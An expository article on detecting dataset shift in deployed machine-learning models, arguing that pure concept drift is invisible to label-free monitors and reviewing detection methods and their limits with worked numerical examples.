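# Detecting dataset shift from unlabeled inputs, and why concept drift stays invisible

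## What a monitor of a deployed model can see, and the kinds of shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives later, in use. For example, a hospital may replace its X-ray machines after buying a model that reads X-rays, or a bank may score loan applicants during a recession with a model built before it. The model's predictions may then get worse even though the model hasn't changed. Shift detection is the attempt to notice such a difference from the incoming data, usually before anyone knows which predictions were right. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) took the term "dataset shift" from an earlier book and recommended it for every case in which the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers differs between training and use.

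### Inputs now, labels later

The models discussed here take an input, X, and predict its label, Y. For a fraud model, X describes a card payment and Y is "fraud" or "genuine". Developers start with source data, which are inputs whose labels they know. They train the model on one part of these data and measure its accuracy on another. Then they freeze the model and run it on deployment data, which normally arrive without labels.

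*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers monitor a deployed model. They keep a reference batch of labeled data on which they know how well the model performs. They then divide the stream of new inputs into consecutive windows, such as days or weeks, and compare each window with the reference batch. A shift detector is any procedure that makes this comparison and either raises an alarm or doesn't.

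Some labels arrive eventually. A payment is found to be fraudulent when the customer complains or a chargeback comes in, and a borrower defaults months after the bank has paid out the loan. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 120 days or more as a common observation window for evaluating fraud models in payment systems. The labels that arrive early are also a biased sample. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), fraudulent payments are labeled quickly, while most genuine ones are labeled only after a fixed period. Accuracy computed from last week's labels is therefore based on a sample with far too much fraud.

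In lending, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, however long it waits. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that the model's own decisions censor the labels, and that an evaluation on the remaining cases can be biased. In medicine, labeling can also require paying for a specialist's time. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe labels after deployment as often late, costly or missing. They also cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

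### What a measured accuracy assumes

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 held-out source examples right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then puts the true accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure, at 95% confidence. "True accuracy" here means accuracy on the distribution that produced those 10,000 examples. If deployment data follow another distribution, neither the 95% accuracy nor the 1.4-point margin applies to them. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) notes that most of machine learning rests on the assumption that all the data are independent draws from one distribution, abbreviated IID ("independent and identically distributed").

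It helps to write out what accuracy depends on. For a fixed model f,

accuracy = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y = f(x) | X = x)

The formula multiplies the frequency of each possible input x by the chance that the model's answer to it is correct, then adds up the products. Since the model f does not change, its accuracy can change only if the distribution of inputs, P(X), or the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y|X), changes. Unlabeled inputs provide information about P(X), but none about P(Y|X) without further assumptions.

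More testing before release would not remove the difficulty. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that such tests mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Their report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on three workshops and a literature review and lists drift detection among the challenges in monitoring.

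### Two factorizations, three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. One can write it as a product in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The product P(X) · P(Y|X) describes a patient first by her X-ray, then by the probability that she has pneumonia given that image. P(Y) · P(X|Y) describes the same patient first by whether she has pneumonia, which depends on the overall rate, then by how likely her X-ray is given that diagnosis. The usual kinds of shift occur when one or both factors in a product change.

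In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a clinic that used to treat mostly young adults begins to admit pensioners. The mix of patients changes, but a patient of a given age with given findings is as likely to be ill as before.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, more people have influenza in January than in July, but the illness produces the same symptoms in both months.

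In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a person who reads property news while looking for a flat. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to her, but articles about holiday homes are not. Then she buys a house and starts thinking about holidays. The correct labels have now swapped, though the same kinds of article keep arriving in the same proportions. Concept drift is called pure when, as here, P(X) does not change.

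The definitions leave some of the four distributions unspecified. González and colleagues worked through the cases and determined most of the missing entries. The table follows their reasoning and allows for exceptions.

| Kind of shift | Inputs, P(X) | Labels given inputs | Labels, P(Y) | Inputs given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | same | may change | usually changes |
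| Label shift | changes, if the classes differ in their inputs | usually changes | changes | same |
| Pure concept drift | same | changes | may change | changes |

Which factor is likely to stay fixed depends on how the data are generated. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak can change the number of sick people without changing their symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "label shift" only for problems in which the label causes the input, and "covariate shift" only for problems in which the input determines the label. Their example of covariate shift is card fraud, where the user's behavior determines whether there is fraud. The assumed causal direction is a reason to expect one kind of shift over another, but a bank or a hospital can get that direction wrong.

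### Where the kinds overlap

The kinds of shift in the table can overlap. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses diagnosis from a single symptom to show how the covariate-shift assumption can fail. In an example with invented figures, 90% of pneumonia patients cough, 10% of other patients do, and 1% of all patients have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 patients, 9 cough with pneumonia and 99 cough without it, so about 8% of coughing patients have pneumonia. Then an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 10%. Patients with and without pneumonia cough at the same rates as before, so P(X|Y) has not changed and this is a label shift. But now 90 patients in 1,000 cough with pneumonia and 90 cough without it, so P(Y|X), the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia, has risen from about 8% to 50%.

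Strictly by the definitions, then, most label shifts are also concept drifts, though not pure ones, because the distribution of inputs changes along with that of the labels. In the example, the share of patients who cough rises from 10.8% to 18%, which a detector with enough data would pick up.

Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. González and colleagues construct a case in which the two classes occupy separate ranges of one measurement, so each value belongs to only one class. If one class becomes more frequent, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. P(Y|X) does not change either, because every value still belongs to the same class as before. The shift therefore fits both definitions.

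The kind of shift affects how an alarm should be interpreted. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model, trained in August, that labels about 0.1% of patients positive for months and then 5% in January. The model has not changed, so the distribution of X-rays must have. The hospital may have begun to X-ray sicker patients, while the chance of pneumonia given a particular image stayed the same. That would be covariate shift, and the model's probability for each image would be as accurate as before. Or there may be an outbreak, which would be label shift. A model trained on a population with little pneumonia would then underestimate its probability in doubtful cases, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate would be above 5%. The two kinds of shift require different corrections, but *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) reports that, under its assumptions,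 they cannot be distinguished from the data alone. A method that estimates the new class frequencies without labels therefore has to assume a kind of shift. Most such methods assume label shift, but some assume covariate shift.

Faults in the data pipeline make the kinds of shift even harder to tell apart. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will leave, partly from how much each has listened lately. If a faulty join between two database tables fills this column with zeros for many active customers, recorded activity falls, much as it would if people had really lost interest. But a recorded zero now often belongs to an active customer, so customers with a recorded zero are less likely to leave than before. P(X) and P(Y|X) have both changed in the recorded data, although customers' behavior has not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought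 that cases in which both factors change were rarer than the other kinds, and considered them impossible to solve at the time.

### Rival names

Data-stream researchers and many engineers use other terms for the same distinctions. "Data drift" and "feature drift" usually mean a change in P(X). In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), "virtual drift" also means a change in P(X), "real drift" means a change in P(Y|X), and "concept drift" means any change in the joint distribution (dataset shift). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds "mixture drift" for a change in both P(X) and P(Y|X). Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

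Some of these terms have conflicting definitions. *CaDrift* (2026) calls real drift "distributional shift", which elsewhere can mean any shift. Gama and colleagues list several older meanings of "virtual drift", including a change in the data that moves the decision boundary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a definition of covariate shift in which P(Y|X) changes, although the usual definition keeps it fixed. Dolin and colleagues use "concept drift" only when P(X) stays the same, but many others do not require this. Whether a tool can be said to detect concept drift without labels can therefore depend on the definition used.

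### False alarms, power and p-values

Two samples from the same distribution will differ by chance, so a detector needs a rule for how much difference is too much. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the source data and deployment data come from the same distribution. The test computes a single number from the two samples, called the test statistic, which tends to be larger the more the samples differ. If it exceeds a critical value, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the monitor raises an alarm.

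Suppose exactly half of the payments in a very large source dataset exceed 40 euros. A bank checks new payments in windows of 20 and raises an alarm if at least 15 or at most 5 of them exceed 40 euros. If nothing has changed, the count behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, and the bank raises an alarm for 4.1% of windows on average. This is the false-alarm rate, also called the Type I error rate. With one window a day, the bank should expect about 15 false alarms a year.

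Suppose 16 of today's 20 payments exceed 40 euros. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme (16 or more, or 4 or fewer) if the null hypothesis is true, which here is 1.2%. A common rule is to raise an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5%. The calculation assumes that nothing has changed, so the p-value is not the probability that nothing has changed, though many people read it that way.

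Power is the probability of an alarm when a particular shift has occurred. If the share of payments above 40 euros has risen to 70%, the bank's rule detects the change in a given window only 42% of the time, so a missed shift, or Type II error, is more likely than an alarm. A larger window increases the power considerably. With 100 payments, and an alarm when 61 or more or 39 or fewer exceed 40 euros, the false-alarm rate is 3.5% and the power against the same shift is about 98%. But a detector has no single power, because power depends on the shift. If the amounts became twice as spread out while half of them still exceeded 40 euros, this rule would detect the change no more often than it gives false alarms, whatever the size of the window.

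For most detectors, the false-alarm rate is hard to calculate, and textbook formulas can miss the intended rate. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) set it by experiment. They split the source data at random into two parts, ran the detector on the pair, and repeated this 100 times. Random parts of the same data have no shift between them, so the p-values show how the detector behaves without shift. They then set the alarm threshold at the 5th percentile of those p-values.

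All of this concerns whether two sets of data differ. Dolin and colleagues distinguish this from a test whose null hypothesis is that the model's performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance, τ, which the user chose in advance. The hospital or the bank actually fears a drop larger than τ, and they need labels from deployment to test for it directly.

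## Why concept drift leaves no trace in the inputs

Testing more payments at a time gives the bank's rule more power only because the distribution of amounts has changed. In pure concept drift that distribution stays the same, so a detector without deployment labels will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed, no matter how many inputs it tests. This follows almost directly from the definitions.

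### The argument, premise by premise

1. A shift detector computes its verdict from the source data, the unlabeled deployment inputs, the monitored model and perhaps some random numbers, for example to shuffle the data.
2. The source data and the model date from before deployment, and the random numbers have nothing to do with it. So a change in deployment can affect the verdict only through the inputs.
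3. The probability of receiving any particular batch of inputs depends on P(X) alone. One can think of each case as arising in two steps, an input from P(X) and then a label from P(Y|X). Changing how the labels arise does not change which inputs arrive.
4. In pure concept drift, P(X) stays the same.

It follows that the verdict has the same distribution whether or not P(Y|X) has changed. Written out, with D for the source data, X₁ to Xₘ for the deployment inputs, f for the model and R for the random numbers,

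verdict = g(D, X₁, …, Xₘ, f, R)

where g can be any procedure whatever. Everything inside the brackets has the same distribution with and without the drift, so

P(alarm | pure concept drift) = P(alarm | no shift)

The left side is the detector's power against the drift, and the right side is its false-alarm rate. This holds however large the number of inputs, m, is. Suppose that large payments become more likely to be fraudulent and small ones less likely, while the distribution of payment amounts stays the same. The bank's rule still raises an alarm in 4.1% of windows of 20 payments and 3.5% of windows of 100, the same rates as without the drift, so any alarm in the week of the drift is a coincidence.

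The argument applies to tests on the raw inputs and also to monitors of a fixed model's class scores, confidence or internal features, because the model computes all of these from X. It also applies to any combination of these, and to the "unsupervised drift detectors" of the data-stream literature as long as they use no deployment labels. If successive inputs depend on one another, as a sensor's readings do, the argument still holds when P(X) is taken as the distribution of the whole sequence.

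This conclusion is generally accepted. *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021), a research report from the software company Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, calls the task impossible. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of drift detection in unlabeled data streams, likewise treats changes in P(X) as the only relevant ones in that setting. Practice reflects this too. According to the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), changes in inputs and predictions receive substantial attention, while only two of its sources monitor concept drift.

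Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the argument on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, using a simple model fitted to the 2008 loans. Four monitors compared the inputs, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence in each later year with those of 2008. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted", of 3% of the 2009 loans, raising the share each year until it reached 25% in 2013, where it stayed. In all ten years, every monitor gave exactly the same reading as without the flips.

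Flipping outcomes could not have changed the monitors' readings, as Solozobov points out, because the monitors never use the outcomes. The experiment could only have exposed a fault in the code. Its baseline is more instructive. Even without tampering, all four monitors had crossed their alarm thresholds by 2012 because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. An operator would have seen the same standing "critical" alert whether or not a quarter of the outcomes had been flipped.

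Disagreement between fixed models cannot reveal concept drift when P(X) stays the same, because the models then disagree on the same share of inputs as before. Solozobov also recommends monitoring disagreement as a possible sign of concept drift even when the input distribution appears unchanged, but this can at most reveal a change in P(X) that the other monitors missed.

### A content filter after a rule change

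Suppose a platform uses a filter to decide which posts to publish. Posts about one weight-loss drug make up 20% of traffic, and the platform allows all of them. The filter makes the right decision 98% of the time on every kind of post. Then the platform bans the topic. We assume for now that people keep posting as before.

| Per 10,000 posts | Before the ban | After the ban | Known without labels? |
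|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about the drug | 2,000 | 2,000 | yes |
| Drug posts that the filter allows | 1,960 | 1,960 | yes |
| Correct decisions on drug posts | 1,960 | 40 | no |
| Correct decisions on other posts | 7,840 | 7,840 | no |
| Accuracy | 98% | 78.8% | no |

After the ban, the filter should block every drug post, but it blocks only the 40 that it used to block by mistake. Its errors rise from 200 to 2,120 per 10,000 posts, yet it allows the same posts as before, with the same confidence. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore has a 5% chance of raising an alarm on the day of the ban, even if it compares ten million posts.

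The same rule change could also have raised the filter's accuracy. If the filter had been wrongly blocking 98% of the drug posts, the ban would have raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 98%, and a detector would have been just as uninformative. So Cloudera Fast Forward Labs goes too far in claiming that concept drift always lowers a model's performance.

### Perfect knowledge of the inputs

An operator might want an estimate of the model's accuracy on deployment data as well as an alarm. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked when such an estimate is possible. They assumed perfect knowledge of the source distribution P(X, Y) and of P(X) in deployment, and they allowed P(X) to change between the two.

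A quantity is identifiable if what is known leaves only one possible value for it. Proposition 1 in their paper states that, without further assumptions, accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if P(Y|X) in deployment is. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because when only one P(Y|X) is possible, one can calculate accuracy from it and P(X).

For the other direction, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X), A and B, both fit what is known but differ on some inputs that actually occur. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under A than under B, and answers 1 wherever label 1 is less likely under A. Wherever A and B differ, this classifier is wrong more often under A, so its overall error is higher under A. The available data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the error.

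The proof relies on a specially chosen classifier, so its result may not hold for every model. For a particular model, the differences between A and B might cancel. If the model's chance of being right were 10 percentage points higher under B than under A on half of the inputs, and 10 points lower on the other half, its accuracy would be the same under both. But concluding that accuracy is unchanged requires knowing that the differences cancel, which is itself an assumption about the shift.

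Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They include their own method, average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the share of inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

Their illustration uses a single measurement and two bell curves, described here with invented numbers. Healthy patients' values of some blood measurement follow a bell curve centered on −1, and ill patients' values follow one centered on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the source data, 10% of patients are ill. The most accurate rule calls a patient ill if the value exceeds 1.10, and it misclassifies about 7.0% of patients. In deployment, the values follow an even mixture of the two curves.

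The change may be label shift, with an outbreak making half of the patients ill while values among the ill and among the healthy are distributed as before. The rule then misclassifies 27.9% of patients. Or it may be covariate shift, in which high values have become more common but a patient with a given value is as likely to be ill as before. About 26% of patients are then ill, and the rule misclassifies 13.7%. The error rates differ because patients with the same value have different chances of being ill under the two shifts. For example, the rule classifies a patient with a value of exactly 1 as healthy. Her chance of being ill is still 45% under covariate shift, but 88% under label shift.

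The distribution of values is identical in the two cases, so no analysis of the values can show whether the error is 13.7% or 27.9%. Garg and colleagues write that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because both are 15.9% if half of the source patients are ill and the rule's threshold is 0. But a few such coincidences don't provide a method that works in general.

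### Drift that moves the inputs too

Pure concept drift is arguably an idealized case. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs notes that changes in P(X) and in P(Y|X) often occur together. After the ban, for example, some people who post about the drug will stop, and others will switch to code words. A detector may well raise an alarm at this change in the inputs, and the alarm may lead somebody to discover the change in P(Y|X).

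This is true, but the alarm responds to the new P(X), and it would have been equally likely if the rules had stayed the same. Suppose drug posts fall from 20% to 15% of traffic. The filter is still right 98% of the time if people have lost interest in the drug, but only 83.6% of the time if the platform has banned the topic. The alarm is evidence of concept drift only to the extent that changes in P(X) and changes in the rules tend to happen together on this platform, and the operator has to know that from another source.

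Solozobov also tested this case. He added the same random noise to the borrowers' incomes and two other inputs in two copies of the loan data, and in one copy he also flipped up to 20% of the outcomes. The monitors reacted to the noise, but their readings for the two copies were identical in every year.

Past experience is an especially poor guide when someone profits from making the inputs look ordinary. A fraudster who finds a new trick has a strong incentive to keep the payments similar to everyone else's. Solozobov lists attacks that preserve P(X) among the things monitoring cannot detect without labels.

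### What an assumption adds

In the pneumonia epidemic described by Lipton and colleagues, P(Y|X) changed, yet the change can be calculated without any new diagnoses, so the epidemic looks like a counterexample. If patients with and without pneumonia cough at the same rates as before, the pneumonia rate must be 10% for 18% of patients to be coughing now, and the new P(Y|X) follows from these rates.

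Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that, under label shift, P(Y) has changed if and only if the model now predicts the classes with different frequencies, provided two conditions hold. The source data must contain every class that occurs in deployment, and the model's table of predicted against true classes must be invertible, which roughly means that its predictions distinguish between the classes. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) finds that a change in P(X) can be a powerful indicator of a change in P(Y) under label shift. The indicator's power depends on the number of unlabeled inputs and on how strongly inputs and labels correlate.

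None of this contradicts the argument, because the label-shift assumption excludes pure concept drift. If P(X|Y) is fixed and differs between two classes, P(Y|X) can change only if P(Y) changes, and that changes the mixture of inputs. Without the assumption, the inputs don't determine how common each label is. Suppose instead that a harmless cold is going round, and that a coughing patient is as likely to have pneumonia as before. Then 18% of patients cough, as in the epidemic, but only about 1.6% have pneumonia instead of 10%.

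The assumption can also fail without any sign in the inputs. The drug ban changes P(X|Y) because the posts that break the rules now include a kind that was previously allowed. The filter still predicts "allow" and "block" as often as before, so a test that assumes label shift would detect no change in P(Y), even though the share of posts that break the rules has risen by 20 percentage points.

### Complaints, corrections and other labels

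The platform would probably learn of the filter's mistakes from its users. If readers report one in a hundred of the drug posts that are still up, the platform receives about 20 more reports per 10,000 posts. Spam filters also use reports from users about messages that got through, according to Cloudera Fast Forward Labs. The payments company Stripe uses customers' disputes as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse, according to Solozobov.

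These signals carry information about P(Y|X) because they are labels. A reader who reports a post is claiming that the filter was wrong to allow it. A detector that uses these reports no longer depends on unlabeled inputs alone, so the argument's first premise is false and its conclusion doesn't apply. But the labels are only partial. Readers can't report posts that the filter has blocked, so wrongly blocked posts are discovered only if their authors appeal. The number of reports also depends on how many readers have heard of the new rule.

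A random sample avoids this bias and can be small. If moderators check 100 random posts a day, they should find about 2 wrong decisions before the ban and about 21 after it. An alarm set at 6 or more errors would go off falsely on 1.5% of days and would almost never miss the ban. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quotes an estimate that labeling 0.5% of all tweets for hate speech would cost $50,000 a day. A platform needs far fewer labels than that to detect a fall in accuracy this large, though detecting a smaller fall would take more labels.

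With labels, detecting pure concept drift is an ordinary two-sample problem, because the drift changes the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Detection is harder if P(X) may have changed too. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) calls a detector universal if, given enough data, it is more likely to raise an alarm on any stream that drifts than on any stream that doesn't. Such a detector exists for changes in P(X) but not for changes in P(Y|X), even when every input has a label.

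Roughly speaking, concept drift is hard to detect because exactly the same input seldom occurs twice. A detector has to compare the labels of similar inputs from different periods, and those labels may differ because of drift or because the inputs were not quite alike. Restricting the possible distributions makes detection easier. For example, a valid test exists for Gaussian data.

### Recording more variables

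Whether a change counts as concept drift also depends on what the operator records. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs gives the example of a clothing shop's customer who moves from the tropics to Alaska, so that warm coats become relevant to her and light shirts irrelevant. It classifies this as concept drift with no change in P(X), but it also lists the customer's location among the model's inputs. If the shop records her location, the move changes P(X).

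A small case with numbers makes the dependence clear. An online shop predicts whether a customer wants the item on the screen, and half of the items it shows are parkas. Of the customers in cold places 90% want a parka, and of those in warm places 10% do. Last year 20% of customers lived in cold places, and this year 60% do. For any recorded input X and unrecorded variable Z, here the location,

P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X)

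so the chance that a customer wants a parka was 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% last year and is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% now. If the shop records only the item, this is pure concept drift. Half of the items are still parkas, but a model that has learned to predict "not wanted" for parkas is now right about them 42% of the time, down from 74%. No detector that runs on these records has any power beyond its false-alarm rate.

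Suppose the shop had recorded location in both years. The chance that a customer in a given place wants a parka is the same as last year, but the share of customers in cold places has risen from 20% to 60%. A detector could find that change with a few dozen customers. With location as an input, the same event is a covariate shift. A model that also uses location is right about parkas 90% of the time in both years.

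Hinder and colleagues prove that there is no concept drift exactly when the label is independent of time given X. This means that someone who knows the input cannot predict the label any better by also knowing the date. In the shop, the date helps to predict the label only because it is a clue to where customers live, so it adds nothing once location is part of X.

Recording more variables can therefore be a remedy, but somebody has to think of the right variable before the drift occurs. A new variable may also take values for which there are no labels. If the platform recorded which version of its rules is in force, the ban would show up in the inputs at once, as a value that never occurred in the source data. But no source post has a label under the new version, so the platform would get an alarm without learning how accurate the filter now is. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases from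 covariate shift by requiring that every deployment input could also have occurred in the source data.

If the date itself were an input, there would be no concept drift by definition, because X would already contain the time. But every new date would differ from all the dates in the source data, so the detector would raise an alarm every day.

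## Methods said to detect concept drift without labels

Many methods are nevertheless presented as "unsupervised concept drift detection". Some use the broad definition of concept drift, which includes any change in the data. Others assume that a change in P(Y|X) will also change the inputs in some particular way, so their alarms can be useful only while that assumption holds.

### Counting uncertain predictions

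Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, monitor the share of inputs close to the classifier's decision boundary, where it is least certain. They call this share the margin density and their method MD3. For one version of the method, an input lies in the margin if the estimated probabilities of the two classes differ by at most 0.5. For a spam filter, this means every email with an estimated spam probability between 25% and 75%:

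margin density = (emails with a spam probability of 25–75%) / (all emails)

MD3 computes a reference value and a standard deviation from the labeled training data. It then updates a moving average with each new input and raises an alarm if the average departs from the reference, in either direction, by more than a chosen number of standard deviations (two in the experiments). After an alarm, MD3 requests labels for the next batch of inputs and retrains the model if its accuracy has dropped.

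MD3 works without labels only until it raises an alarm. It then requests labels to check whether the drift is real. This check catches false alarms but not missed drift, because MD3 never requests labels if the margin density stays the same.

Sethi and Kantardzic write that their method, MD3, can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)". They reason that a robust classifier spreads its weight over many features. If spammers change some features of their emails, those features may point to "genuine" while the rest still point to "spam", and the email lands in the classifier's margin. One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they used a classifier that relies on few features, MD3 detected no drift in a stream of phishing websites.

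Suppose 10% of emails lie in a spam filter's margin. If spammers begin to copy the wording of real invoices and another 15% of emails move into the margin, the margin density rises to 25% and MD3 raises an alarm. If the emails stay the same but users come to regard every newsletter as spam, the margin density stays at 10%. It would stay there even if the correct label of every email in the margin flipped, because MD3 counts those emails without using their correct labels.

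MD3's main advantage is that many harmless changes in the inputs don't trigger it. On an artificial dataset, Sethi and Kantardzic shifted the data by the same distance toward the boundary and away from it. A measure of change in the features gave 0.58 both times. With a linear classifier, the shift toward the boundary raised the margin density by 42 percentage points and the error by 5. The shift away from it hardly changed the margin density and did not raise the error. But when they moved all the features drastically, far from the boundary, the error rose by 50 points while the margin density fell by 5. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare.

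They also added drift to six real datasets by exchanging the values of several features within one class. MD3 detected the change in all six when the features were important to the classifier. When the features were unimportant, MD3 raised no alarms, while the feature-based detector used for comparison raised at least one false alarm on every dataset. These results support the claim that MD3 raises fewer false alarms, but exchanging feature values changes the inputs, so the experiments contain no pure concept drift.

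### A second model that imitates the first

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) monitors the disagreement between two models. It first trains the model that will make the predictions, called the teacher. It then trains a second model, the student, on the same inputs, with the teacher's predictions in place of the labels. In use, both models classify every new input. A standard change detector, the Page–Hinkley test, keeps a running total of how far the disagreement exceeds its usual level and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. The method then requests labels and uses them to retrain both models.

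Cerqueira and colleagues hypothesize that a change in P(Y|X) will disturb the agreement between teacher and student. They offer no proof, and they acknowledge that without labels they are "restricted to use p(X)".

Suppose a company predicts from the weather whether demand for its rental bikes will be high or low, and teacher and student agree on 96% of hours. The company then doubles its prices, and demand is now low in weather that used to bring high demand. The two models don't change between alarms, so if the distribution of weather stays the same, they still agree on 96% of hours, however many of their predictions are wrong. A heat wave beyond anything in the training data could reduce their agreement to 80%, because training did not make them agree at such temperatures. STUDD would then raise an alarm even if customers responded to the heat exactly as the teacher predicted.

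Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams and measured performance by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when predictions match the correct labels only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always match. On a stream of insect recordings with an abrupt change in the features, STUDD scored 0.79, the same as a detector with immediate access to all labels, while a model that was never updated scored 0.56. On a stream of bike rentals, STUDD and the model without updates both scored 0.02, while the detector with labels scored 0.31. STUDD requested no labels after the initial batch on that stream, which means it never raised an alarm.

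STUDD's failure on the bike data may not be due to concept drift alone. A test on the individual features raised alarms almost continually on that stream and reached a kappa of 0.33, though it required labels for 98% of the data. So some features did change, and STUDD probably missed an input change that the feature test could detect. STUDD generally requested far fewer labels than the feature test, but it ranked lowest on average for predictive performance among the four unsupervised detectors.

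### Inferring the boundary from the shape of the data

Some detectors are said to report real drift while ignoring changes that affect only the inputs. The Gaussian Split Detector, for example, assumes the data follow bell curves. It fits a mixture of these curves to unlabeled inputs and monitors the decision boundary that the mixture implies.

The blood measurement example shows how this can work. Its values follow two bell curves, centered on −1 for healthy patients and on +1 for ill ones. This time half of the patients are ill, so the best boundary is 0. If the illness changes and the curve for ill patients moves to +2, the two curves cross at 0.5 instead of 0. With enough patients, one can recover both curves from the values alone. If each curve still belongs to the same diagnosis, they give the new boundary and the new P(Y|X) without new labels.

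Nobody can check that assumption from the values alone. Suppose the curves stay where they were, but doctors adopt a stricter definition under which only a random half of the patients in the upper curve count as ill. Every value is as common as before, and the fitted boundary remains at 0. The detector is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm than before, although the model's accuracy falls from 84% to 67%.

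The method can also report real drift when only the inputs have changed. A clinic might start admitting patients with higher values. The distribution of values could then look exactly as if the upper curve had moved to +2, even though the probability of illness at any given value hasn't changed. The best boundary would still be 0, but the detector would report 0.5.

Even when the assumption holds, P(Y|X) can change while the boundary stays constant. If the curves move apart to −2 and +2, the boundary stays at 0, but the chance that a patient with a value of 0.5 is ill rises from 73% to 88%. A detector that monitors only the boundary will miss this change. That is reasonable if the model only has to output "ill" or "healthy", but a doctor who uses its probabilities would want to know about the change.

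### Tests on real and altered streams

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) examines ten algorithms that need no labels at any stage. It tests seven on eleven real-world data streams and leaves out the other three because they were too slow or depended on chance. After the experiments, it singles out three detectors, including the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), which trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

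Real streams are realistic tests, but researchers seldom know which factor changed in them. If accuracy falls and a detector raises an alarm, the stream may contain a covariate shift, a concept drift or both, so the alarm doesn't show that the detector responds to changes in P(Y|X). Solozobov cites the benchmark by Lukats and colleagues as confirmation that fully unsupervised detectors miss changes in P(Y|X) unless P(X) changes too.

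Solozobov found that flipping outcomes left every label-free measure exactly unchanged, both in the loan data and in 590,540 online transactions recorded over 182 days. The transaction inputs were much more stable than the loan inputs, with his measure of input drift staying below 0.07 throughout, whereas it exceeded 0.50 in every later year of the loan data. An operator watching the transactions would therefore have seen little sign of a problem, whether or not the labels had been altered.

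### Labels help, but error rates have gaps too

Monitoring the model's errors on labeled data doesn't reliably detect concept drift. Hinder and colleagues show that P(Y|X) can change without changing the error rate, and that the error rate can change when P(Y|X) doesn't.

Concept drift can leave a fixed model's overall error rate unchanged. Suppose a content filter wrongly allows posts on one topic and correctly allows posts on another, equally common topic. If a rule change then permits the first topic and bans the second, the filter is now right about the first and wrong about the second, so its overall error rate stays the same. Measuring the error rate for each topic separately would reveal the drift.

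Retraining does not always reveal concept drift either. Hinder and colleagues consider classifiers of limited complexity, measured by the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. They prove that, on any set of more than 4(d + 1) points, some concept drift would leave both the best available classifier and its error unchanged. As points are added, the number of ways to label them grows faster than the number of combinations of classifier and error, so with this many points, two different labelings must share the same combination.

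A drift detector can raise an alarm even though P(Y|X) is the same, if the model is too simple for the whole range of inputs. For example, a straight line may fit a curved relation well for young patients and badly for old ones, so the error rises if more old patients arrive. The alarm may still be worth having, since the model has become less accurate, but it does not show that the relation has changed.

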